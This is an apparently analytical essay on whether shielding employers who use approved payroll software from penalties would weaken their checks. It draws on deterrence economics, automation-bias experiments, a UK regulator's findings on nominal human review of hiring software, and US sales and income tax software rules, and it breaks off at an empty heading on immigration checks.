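Even a careful condition may become mere paperwork. Consultants would sell templates, owners would copy last quarter's calculations, and inspectors short of time would look for a signature. Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, sees the same weakness in the EU AI Act's requirement of human oversight. A regulator can observe that a firm assigned and trained somebody, but this doesn't reliably show whether that person could overrule the system. Payroll is easier to check, because an inspector can repeat the calculation for the same five pay slips and compare the answers. A few such tests each year would probably be more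 effective than a longer form.

Lawmakers might prefer a vaguer condition, such as "reasonable checks", which is harder to satisfy with a template. *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985) analyses how such uncertainty affects people who want to maximise their profit. If they know the standard and it is set at the right level, they meet it exactly. If they don't know it, they may escape liability despite doing too little, which encourages them to do less. But each extra precaution also makes liability less likely, which encourages them to do more, and either effect can be stronger.

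An example, which ignores any wages that a check might affect, shows both results. Suppose the owner thinks she has a 1 per cent chance of ever facing the $60,000 penalty, which gives it an expected cost of $600. If the law requires her to check ten pay slips, she will check ten as long as this costs less than $600. If the law requires a "reasonable" number, she might think a court equally likely to settle on five, ten or fifteen. Each five pay slips she checks, up to fifteen, then cuts the expected cost of the penalty by $200. If she does the work herself at $20 a pay slip, checking five costs $100, so she checks fifteen. If she pays a bookkeeper $50 a pay slip, checking five costs $250, so she checks none, though she would have paid $500 to meet the clear rule.

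A sliding penalty doesn't fully solve this. Calfee and Craswell found that if people who fall just short of an uncertain standard pay almost nothing, they have no reason to do more than it requires and always do too little. Lawmakers who want to reduce the penalty in steps should therefore make each step clear.

Employers may well accept a demanding rule in return for clarity. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that greater uncertainty leaves a business worse off even after it adjusts its precautions, which would explain why large, well-advised companies will take less favourable rules if those rules are clear. A regulator could therefore offer employers certainty in exchange for quarterly checks that they would otherwise resist.

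The law could also fine employers directly for not checking, even if they had underpaid no one. Polinsky and Shavell explain that a fine for a risky act can be smaller than a fine for the harm it causes, because it applies more often. A smaller fine would suit a café that could not pay a large penalty. An inspector would only need to ask for the calculations, although employers could still produce worthless paperwork. Employers' groups would be unlikely to welcome this new duty.

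### When penalties are too high

Some supporters of a safe harbour argue that heavy penalties can themselves weaken supervision. This argument is strongest for employers that have already gone a long time without checking.

Suppose the café's owner first thinks of checking after 60 weeks. If there is an error and she finds it, she might have to pay the full $118,000. If she doesn't check, the chance of discovery is still only one in two, so the average cost is $59,000. Checking would therefore cost her an extra $59,000, or an extra $279,000 if the penalty were $500,000. Although the penalty gave her a reason to check before the first pay run, it now discourages her from checking.

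*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), on insurance for AI agents, describes similar behaviour in cyber insurance. Firms that want to limit their liability sometimes prefer lawyers to safety engineers and hide investigation findings that could be evidence of negligence, so other firms can't learn from the failure. The paper predicts the same with AI but does not conclude that liability should disappear. It favours clearer statutes and easier anonymous reporting, and calls blanket immunity in exchange for certification a cruder substitute for liability insurance.

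A safe harbour for all users of approved software would reduce the café owner's problem but not solve it. Without the penalty, checking the old pay slips would cost her $58,000 and not checking would cost an average of $29,000, so she would still be better off not checking. Keeping the penalty but waiving it for employers that come forward works better, because checking and reporting would then cost her $58,000, compared with $59,000 for not checking.

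The margin is only $1,000, before the cost of the check, so the waiver has to be large. Polinsky and Shavell say that a small discount on the expected fine is enough to make people report themselves. But an employer that reports is also certain to owe all the back pay, which it might otherwise have avoided, so even a $1,000 penalty would remove the café's incentive. This supports a self-reporting scheme like the Business Council of Australia's more than it supports protection for employers that never check.

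A maximum penalty for every breach would also give the café little reason to limit the damage. If a shortfall of $4,000 and one of $48,000 drew the same fine, correcting the error early would save the café only back pay. Polinsky and Shavell argue that, for this reason, sanctions should generally rise with the harm. They also argue that very high fines can seem unfair or impose too much risk on people who can't bear it.

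Even the rule of dividing harm by the chance of detection can give too high a figure. Calfee and Craswell found that when the standard is uncertain, the rule is right only in special cases, and the best multiplier can be less than one. This is because taking more care also makes a penalty less likely, which is already a reason to take care. Craswell (1999) reached a similar conclusion in *Deterrence and Damages* about other ways of setting penalties. Under some of them the best penalty is lower than the rule gives, and under others it may be higher. None of this shows that Australia's ordinary civil penalties are too high, since courts can set them well below the maximum.

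Bauer's 2026 paper models a "penalty ceiling" for human oversight, but the penalty is one that a firm promises in a contract, so the paper doesn't settle how high other penalties can go. A firm that sells AI-assisted work, such as an audit, says that a capable person stands behind it. The client can't see whether this is true, so the firm pledges to pay a sum if the work fails. The ceiling is the largest pledge that a court will enforce, as a multiple of the client's actual loss.

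To be convincing, the pledge must be large enough to compensate the client on average. If the client can prove only half of all failures, a firm whose work is worth $100,000 must pledge at least $200,000. Bauer calculates the chance of proof from how easy such failures are to establish and how far the human checker relies on the same AI model that made the mistake. With values of 0.85 and 0.4, both within his range, the chance is 0.85 × (1 − 0.4), or 51 per cent, and the pledge must be about 1.96 times the loss. The firm must also have the capital to pay it, and a court must be willing to enforce it.

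In English law, a court won't enforce a clause whose burden is out of all proportion to a legitimate interest of the other party. Bauer assumes that courts could recognise an interest in keeping human skills available, but only where such pledges work. The ceiling on pledges then depends on what people expect it to be. If people expect courts to enforce large pledges, firms can make convincing ones, so courts see an interest worth protecting and enforce them. If people expect courts to award only the actual loss, no pledge is convincing, so courts see no such interest and award only the loss.

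With his figures for England, the ceiling settles at either one or four times the loss, with the dividing line at 1.77. Other plausible figures put the line between about 1.6 and 2.2. If insurers withdraw cover for AI and a firm can no longer pay 1.77 times the loss, the ceiling can fall to one times the loss and may stay there for a very long time after cover returns.

In the model, the danger is that the maximum penalty is too low for anyone to credibly promise real human oversight. That maximum is limited by what a court will enforce and what the firm can pay. The model does not show that people supervise worse when they fear a large penalty, and if it has any bearing on a safe harbour, it slightly supports the critics' argument.

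Bauer's paper has serious limits even on its own subject. Bauer knows of no court that has recognised the interest he assumes. He based his figures on legal sources and his own earlier work rather than estimating them from contract data. The English maximum of four comes from a case about a default interest rate four times the standard one. He also runs a compliance consultancy, which he discloses. A computer has verified the proofs about the general structure of the model, including the proof that a fallen ceiling stays down, but not the formulas behind the dividing line or the recovery times.

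Bauer's model also excludes work that somebody can check by a fixed method with a definite answer, which covers most ordinary payroll. It might apply to a firm that used a chatbot to advise employers on ambiguous award clauses and promised that a lawyer reviewed each answer.

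## Evidence on whether liability makes people check

No study appears to have measured how a safe harbour for approved payroll software affects how people check pay. Australia has never had one, so the effect could not have been measured there. The closest evidence comes from hospitals, flight simulators and online experiments in which people review suggestions from AI.

For a penalty to reduce underpayments by encouraging checks, the employer has to spend more on checks, the people checking have to be more attentive, and their attention has to turn up errors that they would otherwise have missed. A firm could double its audit budget and still have clerks who approve totals inattentively. Most studies cover only one of these steps.

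### Spending when nobody can sue

The US military provides an unusually clean test of what happens without liability. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) studied a period when active-duty service members treated in military hospitals could not sue over negligent care, but their spouses and children treated in the same hospitals could.

Soldiers and their families differ in age and health, so comparing their care directly would be misleading. Frakes and Gruber therefore also looked at what happened when base hospitals closed and patients moved to civilian hospitals, where everybody can sue. The move gave soldiers the right to sue, which their families already had. If the soldiers' care changed more than their families' care, liability is a plausible cause.

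"Defensive Medicine: Evidence from Military Immunity" found suggestive evidence that immunity from malpractice suits cut spending on hospital stays by about 5 per cent. This supports the critics' premise that organisations take precautions partly to avoid liability. It also suggests that liability can influence people who don't pay for their own mistakes, since a military family sues the government and not the doctor. A payroll officer is in a similar position when her employer pays the penalty.

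Hospital spending includes treatment as well as checks, so the 5 per cent can't be applied directly to payroll. Immunity also went further than the Australian proposals for approved software, most of which would leave the employer owing back pay. But a café owner can cancel a payroll check without breaching any professional standard, while a doctor who skips a test may still have to explain it to colleagues. It is hard to tell whether the effect on payroll checks would be larger or smaller.

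Evidence from payroll is much weaker. In October 2025 Lonergan Research surveyed 540 business and payroll decision-makers at Australian organisations with at least 50 employees. Yellow Canary, which sells payroll compliance software, commissioned the survey. According to IDM's *Payroll complexity drives AI Compliance*, 89 per cent said they had introduced new measures, such as training, audits and better systems, after intentional underpayment became a crime in January 2025.

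That would be a large response to heavier liability, but the survey had no comparison group and relied on employers' own accounts of their diligence. The Woolworths and Coles ruling, which had come out only a month earlier, could also have prompted some of the measures. If the new offence did prompt them, employers were reacting to a law that doesn't cover honest software errors. Employers might misread a safe harbour in the same way and relax their checks more than its terms justified.

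The spending figures also need caution. Organisations with 50 to 199 employees reported spending an average of $186,415 on payroll compliance audits in 2025. Even with 199 employees, that is more than $900 per employee, so some respondents may have included other payroll costs. Across all sizes, average spending was $272,000 out of a budget of about $507,000. The report treats the unspent money as money that employers should have used, but they answered with two months of the year left.

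Regular audits were common, with 35 per cent of organisations auditing every quarter and 5 per cent waiting until a problem arose. Those that waited were less confident about their compliance. But confidence is a poor measure of accuracy, and the survey did not compare pay slips with awards. It also left out employers with fewer than 50 staff, for whom Kate Carnell designed her software shield.

Some of the new spending may not pay for human supervision. The share of organisations that audited by hand in spreadsheets fell from 31 to 23 per cent, while 42 per cent used AI to monitor payroll for compliance problems. An AI monitor may be better than a tired clerk at finding a missing loading, but somebody still has to decide whether the monitor or the payroll program has applied the award correctly.

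### Making reviewers answer for their work

Research on automation bias began largely with aviation. Aviation Today (2000) described an experiment in which Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois in Chicago, and two colleagues put 80 student volunteers in a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. The students who relied only on their instruments responded far more reliably than those with the aid.

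Psychologists distinguish two kinds of mistake that people make with such aids. In an error of omission, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In an error of commission, she follows the machine even though better information shows it is wrong. A payroll officer makes an error of omission if she skips a wrong pay slip because it is not on the exceptions list, and an error of commission if she approves a Saturday rate that contradicts the award open on her desk.

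In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested whether people show less automation bias when they have to justify their performance to somebody. Participants who were accountable for their overall performance, or for the accuracy of their decisions, showed less of it. Because the researchers decided who was accountable, the difference can't simply be due to some people being naturally more careful.

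The results for pilots were less encouraging. In a 1998 study, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had pilots of highly automated aircraft fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed to flag an event or gave misleading cues. Telling pilots that they were accountable had no significant effect on how well they did, but whether they already felt accountable did seem to matter. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1996) had earlier reported, in *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable verified the automation more and made fewer errors.

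The two results are compatible. Pilots answer for their flying every day, so an instruction from a researcher probably added little, while students may never have thought about being accountable. The link between feeling accountable and checking is weaker evidence that accountability makes people check, because conscientious people may do both. An employer also can't make a payroll officer care about errors, only tell her that she will have to explain them.

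If payroll staff respond in the same way, a safe harbour would have little effect on an experienced payroll manager who takes pride in paying people correctly. It could have more effect on a junior clerk who checks only because her manager worries about penalties. The effect on the clerk would depend on whether her manager still asks about errors once the penalty is gone.

Whether accountability makes people check also depends on what they answer for and to whom. A clerk who has to explain why a pay run was late has a reason to approve it quickly. In the accounting working paper *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla note that accountable people often try harder and decide better, but can do worse if they try to guess what somebody else wants. For example, a payroll officer who answers to a cost-conscious finance director may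 look harder for overpayments than for underpayments.

None of these aviation studies involved a legal penalty. They are relevant to the premise that employers check to avoid penalties, but only if employers respond to their own legal risk by holding the people who do the checking accountable. The more recent *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that the size and persistence of automation bias appear to vary with accountability, as well as with the task and the design of the screen.

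### Paying reviewers to be right

Several recent experiments offered people money for correct answers, which is closer to a penalty because people earn less when they make a mistake. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. It treats overreliance, meaning accepting an AI's wrong answer, as a choice in which people weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it. People relied on the AI less when the reward for good performance was higher.

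*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) found a smaller effect when people checked whether AI-written statements were true. It repeated three versions of its experiment, one without AI help and two with it, adding a bonus for correct ratings. The bonus did not raise accuracy overall. It appeared to help on the harder examples, most of which the AI had got wrong, but this result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

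The largest of these experiments found no consistent benefit from a bonus. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, recruited 2,784 people in the United States to each review ten figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. The researchers chose the figures themselves, so they knew which were wrong.

The experiment randomly varied whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, whether people who rejected a suggestion also had to supply the correct figure, and whether accurate work earned a bonus. The task resembles payroll review more than a maze does, because people compare a number with a source document and the correct answer is rarely in doubt.

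Having to supply the correction made people less likely to reject a wrong suggestion. In payroll, approving a pay slip takes one click, while rejecting it may mean working out the right amount, contacting the vendor and explaining the delay. A safe harbour that protects only employers that check would give checkers more reason to overlook errors if it required them to correct each one, record the change and notify the regulator. The employer could reduce this problem by letting checkers mark a pay slip as doubtful and having a colleague do the rest.

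Participants' attitudes towards AI predicted their performance better than anything else Beck and colleagues measured, including age and other demographic factors. Those who were sceptical of AI found more errors and were more accurate. Participants had reported these attitudes a week earlier in a survey that seemed unrelated, so the task probably did not influence their answers. An employer might therefore gain more by choosing a sceptical checker than by paying a trusting one a bonus.

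Other research on pay for this kind of work is also mixed. Beck and colleagues cite one study in which payment by results increased effort and two in which it had no effect, and higher flat pay has not reliably improved quality either. These studies all involved small payments to online workers. A $60,000 civil penalty is much larger, but the employer pays it, and the clerk who missed the error may never hear about it.

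*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared existing studies on the same question and counted nine that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid volunteers from an online platform, who had no stake in tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Evidence of automation bias was much weaker in studies where experts did a task from their own job, which included all four that found no bias.

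The survey suggests that many participants showed automation bias because they had no incentive to review the AI's advice properly. This would support the critics, but experts also know more than volunteers and can spot a wrong answer without extra motivation. Payroll officers might therefore check well even if their employer faced no penalty.

Making checking easier may be more useful than increasing the consequences of missed errors. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), on reviewing AI-written code, draws this lesson from Vasconcelos and colleagues. It argues that telling reviewers to be more careful "treats attention as a personality trait". A pay slip that showed each rule next to the award clause behind it would let a clerk compare them in a minute. A vendor could provide this whether or not its customers had a safe harbour.

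### When attention does not find the error

A reviewer who is trying hard can still miss an error, particularly if she sees the machine's answer first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, published in May 2026, examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. People who saw the model's answers did much better than unaided people on the 46 questions the model got right. On the 76 it got wrong, they did not do meaningfully better, and they adopted a wrong answer more often than not.

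The pattern did not appear when people solved parts of a problem without seeing the model's answers. This supports having checkers work out a pay slip from the award before they look at the software's figure. A checker who sees $405 first may find a reading of the award that gives $405. However, the experiment used only questions on which the AI was unsure, so it is weak evidence of how people treat ordinary payroll results.

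Frakes and Gruber's study of military hospitals is harder for the critics to answer, because it found that immunity reduced spending but found no measurable harm to patients. Either the extra care given under liability did patients little good, or the harm from losing it was too small or too rare to measure. If payroll worked the same way, a safe harbour would save employers money on checks without leaving more workers underpaid.

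Payroll probably doesn't work quite like this. A doctor who orders an unnecessary scan may learn nothing from it, but recalculating any affected pay slip will reveal an error in the overtime rule. A penalty may still encourage unhelpful checks. An employer might respond by requiring another manager's signature on each pay run, which would cost money without making errors much easier to find.

These findings mostly concern the assumption that checking would have caught the errors. They suggest that catching errors depends less on how hard people try than on what they look at and in what order.

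### How often a safe harbour would change the result

The critics also assume that a safe harbour would remove much of what an employer saves by checking. A study of malpractice claims in the US state of Oregon gives a reason to doubt this. In *Greatest Impact Of Safe Harbor Rule May Be To Improve Patient Safety, Not Reduce Liability Claims Paid By Physicians*, Kachalia, Little and colleagues (2014) reviewed 266 claims to see how often a rule protecting doctors who had followed approved clinical guidelines would have changed the result in the doctor's favour. It would have done so in about 1 per cent of them, or roughly three claims.

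A rule like this protects a doctor only if a guideline covered the situation and the doctor followed it. Patients with a strong claim have often been treated by a doctor who did not follow the guideline. A payroll safe harbour would have the same limit if it required employers to use approved software correctly, as the July 2020 version of Carnell's plan did.

For the hypothetical café, with an even chance of discovery, a safe harbour that always applied would be worth $30,000 on average. If it applied in one case in 100, it would be worth $300 and would hardly affect the owner's decision to check, as long as she knew how rarely it applied.

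But a payroll safe harbour could apply far more often than the Oregon rule. If its only condition were buying approved software, nearly every customer would qualify. The Oregon study also took doctors' past behaviour as given, although a safe harbour is meant to change behaviour. As the paper's title suggests, the main benefit of a safe harbour might come from more doctors following the guidelines. A payroll rule could have a similar benefit if its conditions included checks that work, but not if employers only had to buy a product.

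### Human review on paper

An employer can believe that its staff review a machine's results when the staff hardly look at them. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), found this in its work on software that scores and ranks job applicants. Its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*, draws on voluntary talks with more than 30 employers.

UK law gives people extra protection when a significant decision about them is made without meaningful human involvement, including the right to contest the decision and to ask for a person to review it. An employer doesn't have to provide these safeguards if its managers really review each application, so it has an incentive to say they do. A safe harbour that required human checks would give employers the same incentive.

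The ICO contacted 37 employers in 2025, according to the *Introduction* to the report. It met 16 of them online, corresponded with the other 21, and read their privacy notices and risk assessments. Most employers thought their software only supported decisions made by people. The ICO concluded that 16 of the 37 were probably letting the software decide.

The missing checks were usually on rejections. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes a manager whose software marks candidates red, amber or green. Her training tells her to review every score, but she concentrates on the green candidates and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. A manager could easily check pay slips in a similar way, reading the unusual ones closely and approving the ordinary-looking ones, where a small underpayment is most likely to be.

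Managers have a reason to do this. The ICO's *Key findings* gives the example of a company that receives around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. A manager who spent three minutes on each would need 500 hours, or about 13 weeks of full-time work. The company presumably bought the software to avoid that work. The ICO saw the same conflict between efficiency and real review among employers that wanted to stay outside the rules on automated decisions.

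The figure of 16 out of 37 can't be generalised to all employers, because the ICO chose employers that were likely to use these tools, partly from case studies on vendors' websites. It relied on what employers told and showed it rather than watching managers work, and it did not study what happened to applicants. Some firms don't claim any review. Zinc, a background-checking company, surveyed 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel staff, and 37 per cent said they automated rejections entirely.

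The findings weaken the premise that employers check to avoid penalties, since these employers could already face enforcement. But many of them did not think they were breaking the rules, and a penalty can't deter a breach that the employer doesn't recognise. A letter from the regulator seems to have had more effect. All 16 agreed to act on its recommendations, although this may not have changed how managers work. DLA Piper (2026) read the report as a strong signal that enforcement might follow.

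These employers spoke to the regulator in good faith, so a safe harbour that required only good faith would probably have protected many of them. A payroll safe harbour would need a better test of whether anyone had checked the pay slips, and the number a manager approved does not show that. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* makes the same point about code, where the volume that humans review does not show how many defects got through or whether a reviewer ever changed a decision.

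A count of corrections is a little better, but a low count could mean that the software is accurate. An employer could get a clearer answer by adding, say, ten deliberately wrong pay slips to a practice pay run. If the manager found only two, the employer would know that her approval did little to catch errors, without having underpaid anybody.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test of the critics' argument would compare employers with and without a safe harbour. The government could introduce the safe harbour one award at a time, so that cafés had protection a year before shops. Researchers would have to allow for differences between the people doing the checking. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the American public with people at the US Military Academy. Participants identified something, saw an AI's advice and could change their answer. One group switched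 to a wrong answer at a rate of 9.0 per cent and the other at 3.9 per cent, though neither faced a penalty.

The test would also have to be large. Suppose that 5 per cent of employers underpay their staff each year when they check their software and 8 per cent do when they don't. Researchers would need about 1,050 employers in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If somebody recalculated a dozen pay slips for each employer at $50 a slip, the audits would cost about $1.3 million. Confirming the hours with workers would cost more, but the basic audit would cost far less than the $9.9 million the government announced for award technology in 2021.

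Researchers could not replace these audits with official figures, because the Fair Work Ombudsman can recover only underpayments that somebody has found. In 2024–25 it recovered $358 million for more than 249,000 workers, an average of about $1,400 each. If a safe harbour led employers to stop checking, that total could fall, making the policy look like a success, while workers lost more.

*Trust, Accountability, and Reliance on Algorithmic Advice* is an experiment, registered by researchers in India, in which people predict demand for a product with or without an AI tool. The researchers separately vary how accountable each person is for the tool's errors and how much the person trusts it. The trial is due to run until December 2027. It should show whether accountability changes how far people rely on a machine, but not whether employers would spend less on checking their payroll under a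 safe harbour.

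## Reliance on approved systems in tax, immigration checks and housing

Nobody has tried a safe harbour for payroll software, but Americans have argued in other fields about who should be liable when someone breaks the law by relying on a computer system. Twenty-three states protect shops that use approved sales tax software. Federal courts usually refuse to excuse people who blame their income tax software. Congress gave some protection to employers who use an official immigration check on new workers, and the federal housing department once proposed to protect landlords who used a third party's scoring model.

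### Sales tax

In most American states, a shop collects sales tax from its customers and passes it on to the state. The rate depends on the product and often on the customer's address, because counties, cities and special districts can add their own taxes. The file that software firms use to report test results to the states has room for twenty taxing areas on a single sale.

The state can audit a shop that collects too little sales tax and demand the difference, and customers can sue a shop that collects too much. The Multistate Tax Commission's *Customer Remedy Procedures* (2002) identified these as the two main risks for sellers.

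Suppose an online shop sells $100,000 of chocolate-covered nuts a year to customers in another state, which taxes sweets at 7 per cent and exempts other food. If the shop wrongly treats the nuts as exempt, it collects $7,000 a year too little. It will owe that sum itself, since it can hardly ask thousands of past customers for a few cents each.

The Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement, a pact between states to simplify their sales taxes and make them more alike, deals with both risks. It had 23 full member states in August 2026, according to the Streamlined Sales Tax Governing Board's *2026 Streamlined Sales Tax Member State Annual Compliance Reviews* (2026). The agreement has no force by itself, so each member must write the protection into its own law.

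Under the Streamlined Sales Tax Governing Board's *Streamlined Sales and Use Tax Agreement* (2016), a shop can hand all its sales tax work to a certified service provider, which calculates the tax, files the returns and pays the state. It can also run certified software and file its own returns. A large retailer can have its own system certified.

#### Who pays for which mistake

The member states must publish databases of their tax rates and boundaries, and a table that shows how they tax each kind of product. If a state's data are wrong, a shop that relied on them does not owe the missing tax. A shop is also protected if it relied on the state's approval of how certified software taxes a category of products. If the state had approved software that wrongly treated all sweets as exempt, the shop would not owe the $7,000.

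This protection is much wider than what most Australian proposals offered, because it cancels the debt as well as the penalty. Under Washington State law, for instance, protected sellers do not owe the tax or any interest or penalties on it.

The Minnesota Legislature's *Uniform Sales and Use Tax Administration Act* makes the supplier of certified software liable to the state for underpayments caused by errors in the software, but the shop that uses it is still responsible for reporting and paying tax. A certified service provider is liable for the tax on every sale it processes, except for errors for which the state gives relief. Its client owes nothing on those sales unless the client misrepresented what it sells or committed fraud. The state can't audit the client on those sales without probable cause to suspect misrepresentation or fraud, though the member states can jointly check whether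 the provider's system works properly with the client's.

A shop that runs the software itself is still responsible for classifying each product, unless the states have approved that product's classification. If the software taxes sweets correctly but the shop has classified the nuts as ordinary food, the shop owes the $7,000. Applied to payroll, the same rule would make the vendor responsible for the overtime formula, the government for the rates it publishes, and the employer for classifying each worker. Kretschmer and colleagues recommend a similar division of liability by source for AI.

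The agreement also gives some protection to a shop that collects too much tax. A customer has to write to the shop and wait sixty days before suing. If the shop used a certified provider or system and passed on all the tax it collected, the law presumes that it followed a reasonable business practice. The law also presumes that a shop was diligent if it used approved software to look for a customer's exact postal code but could not determine it. The shop can then use the rate for the wider postal area. Where that area contains several rates, the state has to use the lowest and bear any resulting loss.

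#### How certification works

Every member state tests the software. Under the Streamlined Sales Tax Governing Board's *Testing Process for Certification of Service Providers and Automated Systems*, the software firm first receives sample sales with the expected answers and compares its own results with them. Each state can then send the firm further sales that it chooses. A typical entry gives a date, a delivery address, a product code, a price and whether the customer is exempt. The samples should include faulty entries, such as wrong addresses, to test how the software handles them. States can also enter single sales on a website that the firm must keep running day and night.

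Testing continues after approval. Before each quarter, a central office combines the states' samples into one file and sends it to the service providers. For the quarter that starts on 1 October, they receive it by 1 September and must return their results by 16 September, which leaves two weeks to correct a wrong rate before it applies. Certification of service providers also includes a review of their internal controls, security and finances, according to TaxCloud (2022), a sales tax software firm. The scheme has run for years, so it answers one practical doubt about accrediting payroll software, which is whether a regulator could keep up with changes in the law and the product.

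Illinois runs a similar scheme. The Illinois Department of Revenue's rules in the *Illinois Administrative Code* require test samples twice a year, and a provider that changes its system is liable for the resulting errors until the state has certified the new version. A payroll regulator would need a rule like this, because vendors update their programs far more often than anyone could fully retest them.

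According to the Governing Board's testing document, certification does not include a review of how a shop has connected the software to its own systems or matched its products to the software's codes. It also does not cover sales that the shop processes before installing an overdue update. These gaps correspond to wrong settings, wrong classifications and late updates in payroll.

#### The ten-day rule

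If a state decides that a shop or its provider has put a product in the wrong tax class, it sends a notice. The shop then has ten days to correct the classification, after which it is liable for the tax it fails to collect. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Streamlined sales and use tax* (2024) repeats the agreement's rule almost word for word.

The ten-day notice rule is hard to reconcile with the one that denies protection to shops that misclassify their own products, because those shops would have no protection to lose after ten days. The most sensible reading is that the notice matters mainly when the state approved a classification and later reversed its decision. Minnesota's statute supports this reading, since it protects a shop whose classification the state had approved and withdraws that protection only for the period after the notice.

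A ten-day grace period costs little. The state would lose about $192 in tax on the nuts while the shop corrected its records. For the hypothetical café that underpays its staff by $800 a week, the same period would add about $1,140 to the shortfall. A shop also knows exactly when its protection ends, which most of the Australian proposals did not specify.

But the rule depends on the state noticing the mistake. The texts do not expressly cover a shop that spots the error first and keeps quiet. A state could argue that such a shop was no longer relying on the certification, though it would have to prove what the shop knew. A related Minnesota rule does address shops that exploit their protection. If a tax rises with less than 30 days' warning, the state forgives shops that keep charging the old rate for the first 30 days, unless they used the lower rate to attract customers.

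#### Does the shield make sellers careless?

No study appears to have compared the errors of protected and unprotected shops, and the evidence is mostly anecdotal. In SALTovation's *The Solution* (2026), a podcast, the tax consultant Diane Yetter described a client that had collected too little tax because a state's published database was wrong, but owed nothing. The protection worked as its drafters intended, but the case doesn't show whether the client would have caught the mistake without it.

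A shop that uses a service provider probably does check less, but the states seem content with that and even pay for the service. According to the Streamlined Sales Tax Governing Board's *Certified Providers*, the service is free to a shop in any member state where it has little presence, which means less than $50,000 of property and less than $50,000 of payroll there, among other conditions. In an interview with TaxCloud, one of the scheme's leaders compared it to outsourced payroll, which businesses have to pay for themselves.

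More importantly, when certified sales tax software is wrong, the government that certified it bears the loss, so it has a strong reason to test the software every quarter and to send a notice as soon as it finds a mistake. Workers lose the money when approved payroll software is wrong. A faithful copy of the sales tax scheme would have the government pay the café's staff their missing $48,000 if its approval was at fault. No Australian proposal went that far, and a treasury would be unlikely to welcome it, but it would give the regulator the same reason to test properly.

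### Income tax

Americans who do their own income tax returns get no such protection for using software, approved or not. If a return understates the tax by more than $5,000 or a tenth of the correct tax, whichever is greater, the tax authority can add a penalty of 20 per cent of the shortfall. Someone who owes $30,000 and reports $24,000 would have to pay the missing $6,000 with interest, plus a $1,200 penalty. She can avoid the penalty, but not the tax, if she shows that she had reasonable cause for the mistake and acted in good faith.

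A U.S. taxpayer who blames software for an error is making a reasonable-care defence. The most important factor is generally how hard the taxpayer tried to work out the right amount of tax, according to the Tax Court in *Morales v. Comm'r* (2012). The couple in that case blamed the tax software TurboTax for their wrongly claimed homebuyer's credit.

The court usually answers with a line from *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), that tax software "is only as good as the information one inputs into it". This reasoning concerns the cause of the error. Most of these taxpayers typed in the wrong figure or put the right figure in the wrong place, and the program then calculated correctly. These still count as software-caused errors, but the person asking to be excused supplied the data.

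In a 2010 case, Ms Lam had confused capital gains and losses with ordinary income and expenses. *Tax Court Rejects Geithner Defense* (TaxProf Blog, 2010) reports that she cited Wikipedia and compared herself to Timothy Geithner, the Treasury Secretary, who had made mistakes on his own taxes with the same program. The U.S. Tax Court accepted that she and her husband had acted in good faith but upheld the penalties because they had not behaved as a prudent person would. They had neither consulted a professional nor looked at the tax authority's website. The protection that Kate Carnell proposed for Australian employers in May 2020 would have required only good faith.

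*Taxpayer Cannot Blame Software*, in The Tax Adviser, describes a later case, in 2017, where a man who blamed TurboTax for his errors lost for the same reason. In *Broderick v. Comm'r*, a U.S. Tax Court judge called such a program only an aid that depends on careful entry of accurate information.

The U.S. Tax Court also expects taxpayers to review the return their software produces. In *Jacobson v. Comm'r*, it held that relying on software is not reasonable when even a cursory look at the return would reveal the mistake. Tax Notes' *Failure to Review Return Undermines Couple's Penalty Defense* reports that a couple who blamed a feature of the program for their overstated mortgage interest undermined that defence by failing to review the return. So taxpayers who use software still have to enter their data carefully and check the return before filing it.

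#### The taxpayer the court excused

Kurt Olsen did persuade the court to lift his penalty, in 2011. His wife had received income from a trust, reported on a form he did not know. According to *Olsen v. Comr., T.C. Sum. Op. 2011-131* (Iowa State University Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, 2011), he had upgraded his software to handle the trust income, but a data-entry error kept the interest from being reported correctly. The judge repeated the line from *Bunney* but excused Olsen because the mistake was isolated and he had correctly reported where the income came from. His job at the Department of Energy, which required a security clearance, also counted in his favour, presumably because it gave him a strong reason to be honest with the government.

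Marr argued in *You're Only as Good as Your Tax Software* that the court was wrong to approve this defence. The decision sets no precedent, so its practical effect was likely to be small. In 2007, however, the court had also found in *Thompson v. Commissioner* that a taxpayer behaved reasonably in obtaining software.

Olsen's case is easier to reconcile with the others than it looks. He tried to report the income correctly, buying the right version of the program for an unfamiliar form and entering the source of the income, and then made one mistake. The tax authority could still see from the return that the income existed. Lam made the same kind of mistake year after year without asking anyone.

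Few of these taxpayers had found a real fault in the program. Mitchell Williams' *The Case Against Do-It-Yourself Tax Returns* interprets the cases as leaving users responsible unless the software has a programming flaw or gives a wrong instruction. If that is right, the courts might well excuse a taxpayer for a true coding defect, and their position would be close to that of supporters of a payroll shield limited to the vendor's mistakes. The cursory-look test would still apply, but a glance at a pay slip would seldom reveal the café's missing $40.

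The cases do not show whether the threat of a penalty makes taxpayers more careful, because courts see only those who made mistakes and got caught. They are more relevant to the supporters' claim that protection would lead employers to adopt software. Tens of millions of Americans use tax software every year even though courts seldom accept it as an excuse. It saves them time and the cost of an accountant, and a café owner gets much the same benefits from payroll software.

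### Immigration checks

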